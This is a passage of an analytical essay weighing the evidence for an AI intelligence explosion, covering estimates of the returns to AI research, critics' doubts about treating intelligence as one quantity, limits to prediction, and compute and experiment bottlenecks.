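If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into about 93 months, though physical limits would stop the process before then. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes just under six years when r is 1.2 and thirty years when r is 0.7.

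The difference would be hard to see at first. Two doublings take 22 months if r is 1.2 and 27 months if r is 0.7, and a change in budgets or a lucky discovery could easily account for a five-month gap.

An r below 1 does not produce a ceiling either. In the earlier example of squared difficulty, β is 2 and λ is 1, so r is a half. The machines approached level 4 only because each had a fixed time to build its successor. If they could take as long as they needed, then under the equation they would improve by the same amount every year without end. So Walsh's ceiling requires something more severe than this kind of diminishing returns, such as an absolute limit on how efficient software can be.

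From 1971 to 2014 transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. In the equation, dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Chip progress did not run away, because transistors do not do research by themselves and people still supplied most of L. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of about 3 when λ is 1, which makes r about 0.3. Their study is the standard evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, yet its figures for different fields imply values of r on both sides of 1. Critics of the intelligence explosion therefore need evidence about AI software in particular.

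The threshold depends on the strong assumption that more research labour is enough to produce more progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the same threshold in different notation, but finds that it applies only if labour can readily replace computing power.

### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to take a period in which software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, and divide the first growth rate by the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the common estimate that efficiency triples every year. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, r would be 1.2. If it grew fourfold, r would be 0.8. A moderate mistake about how fast effort grew can therefore move r across the threshold.

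Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed study of these returns up to that point. It concludes that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Erdil and colleagues had by far their best data on Stockfish, a chess program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their estimate of about 0.4 for λ for people working on Stockfish. At that value, doubling the number of programmers speeds up progress by only about a third, and r is above 1 only if β is below 0.4. Improving a chess program is a much narrower task than improving a language model, so the Stockfish values may not carry over.

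In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought simulated an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They used 1.2 as their middle value for r but allowed anything from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that Ho and Whitfill more recently used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

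Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty researchers that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Jack Clark, calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. This speed-up is much quicker than the table's figures for an r of 1.2 because the timing also depends on how long the first doubling takes, which the table assumes.

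They describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial. Estimates of this kind may also be too high, because companies were giving researchers far more computing power for experiments while also hiring more of them. If some of the progress came from the extra computing, crediting it all to the researchers overstates r. Separating the two effects requires knowing how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and companies publish little about this.

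In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, questions the assumption that L is proportional to A. He points out that it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all.

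AI can improve by becoming more efficient, which gives more output on the tasks it already does, or more capable, which lets it take over further tasks. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

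How much the human tasks limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the elasticity is zero, no task can make up for any other. Research could then become at most ten times as productive if AI did nine-tenths of the tasks, as in Thorstad's example of the program. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61. By his formula, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold if AI did half the tasks. If it did nine-tenths, the limit would be about 370-fold rather than tenfold, so a modest degree of substitution makes Thorstad's bottleneck much less severe.

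Tadepalli takes rates of progress in efficiency from earlier studies. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons, which he assumes double every four to seven months, with data on how long research tasks take people. He uses these to estimate how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
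| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but Tadepalli found an explosion in only 49 per cent of his simulations, because both returns have to be high enough and the efficiency estimate is close to the threshold. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

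The capability figure is uncertain because METR's tasks come mostly from software, and choosing a good research question may be much harder to automate than writing code. Tadepalli also assumes that very long tasks become rarer in a regular mathematical pattern. His model includes the computing power needed to run the AI researchers but omits what they would need for training and experiments.

Present-day AI offers another possible check, since it already does part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for progress to sustain itself. The index rises by roughly 14 points a year, so AI would have to multiply research effort by about seven every year. A rough calculation from the last two years suggests that the real effect has been smaller. But almost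 no studies measure how research output responds to more capable AI, and the response could increase as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

The estimates do not settle whether r is above or below 1. The central values for AI software are mostly a little above 1, which is some reason to think an explosion possible, but the stated ranges extend well below and well above it. Several estimates also draw on the same few studies of how fast efficiency has improved, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. AI researchers seem to lean towards doubt. In surveys that the DeepMind report cites, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

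The published figures do not justify certainty in either direction. Most central estimates of r are at least 1, so anyone who says that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible has to explain why the true value must be lower. But one interval extends down to 0.45, which is too low for an explosion, so the figures also don't support calling one inevitable, or "unquestionable" as Good did.

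### How long r could stay above 1

All these estimates describe the past, and r can change. Developers may use up the best ideas for making neural networks more efficient, or software may approach the best performance that a given computer allows. Chan and colleagues say that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1. Thorstad makes the same point with world population, which for a long time grew faster than exponentially. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade because people chose to have fewer children, which the formula did not allow for.

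A gradual fall in r would produce something between an explosion and a fizzle. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, as in the table, but r starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 with every doubling. The doublings get shorter until the sixth, which takes about four months, and get longer again from the eighth onwards. Progress peaks at just under three times its initial speed. Software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about five years, compared with ten at a constant pace. Max More's 1998 phrase, "a Surge, not a Singularity", would describe this well, but the same computers could then run a thousand times as many AI researchers, which might be enough to leave human researchers far behind.

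## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep growing

The returns to research, r, describe the efficiency of AI software, which can be measured by the amount of computing a task takes. Good's conclusion was about intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Thorstad holds that anyone who predicts a singularity must first name the quantity that will grow, and for his own discussion he takes it to be general intelligence. Other critics doubt that "more intelligent" means anything definite far above the human level. People can say in what ways an adult is more intelligent than a toddler, but nobody can say what a mind a thousand times as intelligent as an adult would be like.

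### Davis's review of Bostrom

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number with practically no upper limit and writes equations for its growth. Davis wrote that Bostrom would no doubt call this a simplification, but that without it Bostrom has much less reason to expect intelligence to rise quickly from human to superhuman.

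Speed, memory and brain size can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Bostrom stressed that a fairly small increase in brain size gave people enormous power. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution gave animals no comparable power. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs more than ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but mice still survive perfectly well.

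Bostrom also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse. He concluded that machines would cross the small gap quickly. Davis accepted the comparison but argued that the small gap might take longer to cross, because people like Einstein are so rare that scientists know less about what made him exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

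MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations and said a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. Bostrom himself had imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and admitted that nobody would know what it could do. MIRI defends the vague word "intelligence" with a story about a Sumerian merchant who predicts, shortly after the invention of writing, that writing will make society's knowledge grow faster and faster. He would have been right, although nobody can put a number on a society's knowledge.

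That is a fair defence of using the word. But Davis doubted the speed of the change, and the merchant could not have said whether the growth would take decades or thousands of years.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, who proposed the Maes–Garreau law, rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, Kelly (2017) challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, a cat, a dolphin and an octopus. He argued that nobody can, because each animal has its own mixture of abilities. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in most other ways. Calculators and search engines also outperform people at some tasks and fail at others. He concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

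He added that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly therefore expects a burst of new kinds of mind, which he likens to the "Cambrian explosion" of new animals half a billion years ago.

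The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is plainly the better player, even if no formula combines the skills into one score. In the same way, Felten argued, a machine that beat people at every mental skill would be more intelligent than people on any reasonable definition.

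Felten's answer rebuts the charge of meaninglessness, but it sets a very strict standard. By this test a person is not more intelligent than a squirrel, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns. A machine could transform science and still fail the test because people were better at one skill. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one ability after another.

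Kelly's claim about trade-offs has become less convincing since 2017. A single language model can now translate, write software and solve research-level mathematics problems, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But specialized programs are still better at some tasks. For example, an ordinary chess program easily beats any language model at chess.

### Chollet on mind and situation

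François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the first ARC test, objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence does not belong to a brain alone. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence is "situational" and that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In an example quoted by Mind Matters (2018), a human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes that can follow moving things, so Chollet doubted that it would survive for long in the body of an octopus. He also inferred that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do.

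Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, so perfectly general intelligence cannot exist. But that average gives worlds of pure noise as much weight as worlds with regular laws. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe.

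Chollet also complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that a chimpanzee could well describe human intelligence that way, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The comparison with 1517 helps Chollet, since people then had the same brains as people now and accumulated culture makes the difference. The chimpanzee is a better example for MIRI, because chimpanzees raised by families in human homes, with human culture all around them, never learned to speak.

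Both brain and culture matter, but a machine can take in a great deal of human culture by reading, as language models do. Chollet's own tests also put people and machines on the same scale. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet said that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. In 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

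### Skill at AI research

Chalmers had an answer to all three critics. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he restated Good's argument in terms of programming ability rather than intelligence. He argued that people can probably create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can create still better programmers. He added that if programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, those abilities will explode too.

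In this version of the argument, self-improvement requires growth in only one skill, the design of AI systems. It doesn't matter whether dolphins rank above octopuses in intelligence, or whether the machine could control an octopus's body. But the argument also assumes that the other abilities people care about would grow with this skill. MIRI lists as a separate question whether those abilities would rise along with programming or lag far behind.

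Robin Hanson's reason to expect a lag is that theories which improve many abilities at once are rare. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes this view and includes the reply that an AI could improve itself through dozens or thousands of separate changes. That may be so, but thousands of changes take more work than one general discovery.

Walsh doubts even the first half. He thinks believers confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning. People can learn chess or French, but they can do little to improve how they learn, and average IQ rose only slowly over the past century. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech by 2016, but this had not made them any better at designing neural networks.

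That was true of speech recognisers, but some later systems can work on AI itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini models to write and test programs, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1 per cent. This is an example of the step Walsh found missing, though a gain that small proves nothing about an explosion.

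### How the scale decides the shape of growth

The Elo rating used in chess is one of the best scales for any mental skill. A player rated d points above an opponent has expected odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64 per cent.

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs grew exponentially. He took this linear progress from exponential inputs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he reported some readers' objection that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

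Both descriptions fit the same facts. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 40 points a year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Expected odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The points grow linearly, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling every three years. The expected score follows a logistic curve and has almost stopped rising by year 20. A believer could cite the odds and a sceptic the score, both with correct arithmetic.

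The same problem arises with error rates, which Felten discusses in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes. For a system that reads medical scans, the number of mistakes is probably the more useful figure.

When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and software, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. It could still be an explosion if each level let a machine do far more than the one below, but Kurzweil did not say how much more.

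Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. Epoch fits the scores with a formula similar to the one behind Elo ratings, with tests as the opponents, so each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed amount. Steady growth in the index is therefore exponential growth in those odds. The trend doesn't prove either that AI is not accelerating or that an intelligence explosion is under way.

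A change of scale can produce a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a world in which the only activity is chess. Perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. Intelligence then rises steadily to 1 at time 1, with no explosion. Rescoring the same programs as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, gives 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and infinity at time 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, since a program at 0.501 plays only slightly better than one at 0.5.

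Claims about growth are much safer when they are stated as the date a machine first does a particular job, or the number of hours of human work it saves, because a new scale for intelligence would not change either. This is one advantage of METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours of skilled work, though they cover a limited range of tasks.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Speed is the easiest part of intelligence to measure, and Hutter argues that people often mistake it for the whole. Suppose a computer simulates a world of intelligent beings, and its owners make everything in that world run a thousand times faster. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks would speed up with their thoughts. People outside would soon be unable to follow events, but would have no reason to call the inhabitants more intelligent than before.

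If the thinkers speed up but their surroundings do not, they have more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter expects a limit to this, since there is only so much useful thinking to do about a given amount of information.

Walsh adapts Vinge's dog example, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Davis argues more generally that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, provided its users will wait ten times as long.

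MIRI answers that saving time is what matters. It quotes Bostrom's estimate that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than a brain's. At that speed, scientists would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. No existing system comes near this, and current language models write perhaps tens of times faster than people speak.

The two sides are talking about different machines. The dog fails at chess because it lacks an ability that more time would not give it. A machine that can already do a competent researcher's work would get more research done if it ran faster. Speed therefore cannot bring a machine to human level, but it could matter enormously once a machine is there. MIRI concedes that even then, a breakthrough that required a new particle accelerator would have to wait until one was built.

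### Human level and the limits above it

Walsh also asks why anything special should happen at human level. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary widely, so he asks whether the explosion is supposed to start at the level of the average person or the cleverest. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they thought. Walsh argues that anyone who assumes people are intelligent enough to set off an explosion is assuming the conclusion.

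He is right that this point has no special status in nature, but it matters in practice because beyond it, AI research no longer depends on how many people companies can hire. The relevant level is that of a good AI researcher, which machines may reach in some parts of the job years before others.

Intelligence may also have a ceiling not far above the human level. Kelly points out that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as science knows, and asks why human beings could not already be at the maximum. Hutter raises a formal version of this concern. In 2007 he and Shane Legg defined intelligence as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top but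 says he cannot rule it out.

Even if intelligence has a maximum, that maximum could be far above the human level. An average of scores between 0 and 1 has a maximum whether people score 0.9 or 0.0001. Speed also has a limit, the speed of light, which is more than a million times the speed of a nerve signal.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and lists biological limits on the human brain, including the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the slowness of their signals. None of these limits applies to a computer in a warehouse, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest useful level of intelligence were also the highest that a human brain can reach.

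Sotala also cites a long-running study of Americans who did exceptionally well on tests when young. Of those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 19 per cent later held patents. The figure was 7.5 per cent for the top quarter of a less selective group, 3.8 per cent for its bottom quarter, and about 1 per cent for the general population. Schooling and encouragement may explain part of the difference, but the figures show no sign that extra ability stops being useful near the top of the human range.

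Walsh's argument from computational complexity is about problems that are too hard for any computer. Suppose a computer finds the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every possible order. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in the same time. Other problems can't be solved at any speed, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop.

People face the same limits, however, and often get around them by finding a better method. In 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, because their program could rule out nearly all the orders without checking each one. Walsh replies that for some problems even approximate answers are hard to find. This is true and rules out an all-powerful machine, but it doesn't show that designing better AI is one of those problems.

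### Limits to prediction

*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 AI conference paper, argues that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it. If so, intelligence is only as valuable as the predictions it makes possible, and in many systems those predictions improve extremely slowly.

Its example is an object that moves once a second, and its new position in metres is the square of its old position minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the object moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, then to −1.22, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. Anyone who knows the starting point exactly can calculate every later position.

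Now suppose the measurement of x is wrong by a tiny amount e. The rule squares x + e, which gives x² + 2xe + e². Since e² is negligible, the error after one second is about 2xe. At x = −1.65 the error grows 3.3-fold in size, while near zero it shrinks. The paper's results imply that it grows about 1.74-fold a second on average. The forecast fails when the error becomes as large as the movements themselves, which happens after roughly

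T = log(1/e) / log(1.74)

seconds. Because T depends on the logarithm of e, a measurement ten times as accurate adds only about four seconds, however accurate it already was.

| Error in the starting position | How long the forecast lasts |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the size of an atom | 49 seconds |
| 10⁻¹⁶ m | 74 seconds |
| About 10⁻³⁵ m, the smallest length with physical meaning | about 154 seconds |

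A millionfold increase in accuracy makes the forecast last 50% longer. For three bodies that attract one another by gravity, improving the accuracy from the size of an atom to the smallest possible length makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long. Weather is also chaotic, and the paper cites studies that put the limit on local forecasts at 15 or 16 days for any forecaster.

Similar tests with the chess program Stockfish showed shrinking returns from deeper search. Once the program examined about half a million positions, doubling the number changed its chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time. But even a small improvement in moves can substantially affect results. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games, which is a lead of 70 to 150 Elo points.

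Chaos limits prediction, and it rules out any machine that could foresee the course of history. It limits action less. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind but keeps the plane level by correcting for gusts as they come. Someone tracking the object in the example could measure it again every thirty seconds. Designing a faster algorithm doesn't involve forecasting a chaotic system.

Sotala found evidence in studies of human forecasters that prediction has a limit, but also that there is room to improve before reaching it. In one long study, experts predicted distant political events no better than people who merely read newspapers. Over shorter periods, some people do much better than others. In a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the rest were about events 100 days away. The best participants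 had no secret information and probably did not consider vastly more factors. If chaos were the main obstacle, forecasting three times as far ahead should have required enormously more data, so the other participants must have been well short of the limit.

People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes at a time, whereas computer models can include thousands. Sotala concludes that AI could do substantially better than people despite the limits. He adds that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, since he found no practical minimum for how long one would take. This supports his claim only weakly, because the research he reviewed is about how people become experts and was unlikely to reveal such a minimum.

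### What "far surpass" can mean

Good defines his machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". This compares machine and man one activity at a time, as in Felten's example of the centre fielder. The definition does not mention a single scale, so it still has a meaning if Kelly's objection is right. But no machine can satisfy it literally, because two competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe, however intelligent one of them is.

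A sensible version would be that the machine far surpasses people at most activities where there is room to. "Far" then needs a separate meaning for each activity, such as better odds at chess, fewer errors in reading scans or less time to write a program. For some activities, like writing a novel, no good measure exists. This doesn't undermine Good's inference, which relies only on the design of machines, because designs can be compared by cost and performance. His conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" holds only in part, since a machine could be far ahead in computer science and mathematics but barely ahead in long-range political forecasting.

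The least defensible numbers are those that believers attach to intelligence as a whole, such as the billionfold lead over human intelligence on which Kurzweil based his date of 2045. This figure could be true or false as a claim about computing power, but it has no clear meaning as a claim about intelligence, and no one can infer from it what the machines would be able to do.

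## Compute, experiments and the physical world as bottlenecks

A machine far better than people at designing AI would still need computers to test its designs on, data to train them with and factories to make its chips. Greater intelligence alone would not make any of these more plentiful. Some critics who grant that machines will match human researchers therefore expect these resources, rather than intelligence, to limit progress.

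### The slowest part of the system

François Chollet made this argument in the same 2017 essay in which he called intelligence "situational". He compared improving a mind and nothing else to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not raise output if the machines beside it work no faster. When one part of a system improves itself, he wrote, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He pointed out that self-improving systems are common. Robots build better robots and investors reinvest their profits, and neither has led to an explosion. Scientists improve their own tools too, but he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. MIRI reprints long passages of the essay with replies by Yudkowsky.

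Chollet claimed that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents work around shortages, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a good reply to Chollet but a poor argument for an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth can be as slow as an economy's 3 per cent a year.

Yudkowsky conceded part of the objection for AI research itself. He imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times as fast. His guess implies that about 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up. If the share were 20 per cent, progress would be only five times as fast. Chollet thought human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design, which implies a much larger share still, but neither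 he nor Yudkowsky measured it.

### Benthall on hardware and data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to work out which inputs a self-improving machine cannot supply for itself. He started from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If resistance stays constant and the machine's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the added resistance cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows linearly.

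To see whether resistance would rise, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered part of almost every intelligent task. He listed four things that a machine could improve:

| What the machine improves | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | It cannot do better than a perfect calculation |
| Speed of its calculations | The hardware it runs on |
| Its prior, meaning what it assumes before it sees any data | It can improve on this only by learning from data |
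| Its data | No fixed limit, but the data must come from outside |

He concluded that a machine that only rewrites its own software would run into these limits and then need faster hardware and better data. He said this argument was not decisive.

The first two limits are real but may be a long way off. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods cut the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benthall's third limit is mostly a matter of definition. Engineers regularly change the structure of a neural network, which alters what it learns easily, and then test whether the change helped, and a machine could do the same. The point about data is the strongest of the four, because reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made.

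### How far labour can replace computing power

The standard formula behind Nordhaus's tests also states the bottleneck objection exactly, if Y is research output:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution between K and L, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Each input has a weight of one half.

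Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and then AI supplies more and more labour while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however large L becomes. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes (1 + √L)²/4, which grows without limit as L increases.

| Research labour | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
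|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The fourth row is close to what some researchers expect. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, as reported in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). This roughly thousandfold increase in labour would make research twice as fast or more than 200 times as fast, depending on the elasticity.

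Y measures the pace of research, so a ceiling of 2 would limit research to twice its old pace without limiting AI to twice its present ability. The ceiling also rises in proportion to K. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and while that continued, a developer limited by computing power could still make rapid progress. But that progress would depend on how fast people build chips and power stations.

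An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high. With equal weights, unlimited labour raises output by a factor of 2^(s/(1−s)), where s is the elasticity. This factor is 2 when s is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. Showing that the elasticity is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration but not a very large speed-up.

According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the elasticity also changes how high the returns to research, r, must be for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simpler model with labour alone. If it is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2, because better software increases only one of the two inputs. The central estimates for AI software run from about 1.1 to 1.9, which would be enough in the first case but not the second.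 If the elasticity is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, and no such explosion has been observed.

### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, the economists who derived these conditions, also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs would seem to be good substitutes.

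By this measure they are, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion if r is also high enough. But Whitfill and Wu noted that researchers might learn little about a model thousands of times larger from an experiment that was useful for understanding GPT-2. They therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the newest models. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

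The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If calculations become ten times cheaper but the newest models need a hundred times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were replacing staff with it. If experiments were getting more expensive, companies evidently needed them despite the higher price.

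The disagreement is about whether an automated researcher would need full-size experiments. If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, a machine could try a thousand designs with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Human researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to some extent, and this would progressively loosen the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at it. More efficient software does not help in the second version of the analysis, because it makes the experiments and the model they are meant to improve more powerful by the same factor.

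The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this makes the ratio representing full-size experiments constant by assumption. Epoch AI later produced a very different estimate, in which only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same throughout, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

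A proper test would randomly assign research teams either more staff or more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Tom Cunningham and six others, proposes this but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

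### Training takes time

Computing power could also hold back self-improvement because each new model takes time to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names training time as one of two major obstacles, along with the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run. It concludes that both would slow progress but have plausible workarounds.

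A minimum time per generation rules out hyperbolic growth. If each generation takes at least three months and doubles the efficiency of the software, efficiency can rise at most sixteenfold a year. That would still be very fast, but the doubling time would never fall below three months. A developer could shorten the wait by using each gain in efficiency to train a model of the same quality in less time, but would then give up some of the improvement in quality from a longer training run.

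Some improvements may also work only on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the recent progress in methods for training language models helped very large models far more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training computing power (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the methods (A), whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but then doubling T to 20 raises it to 400.

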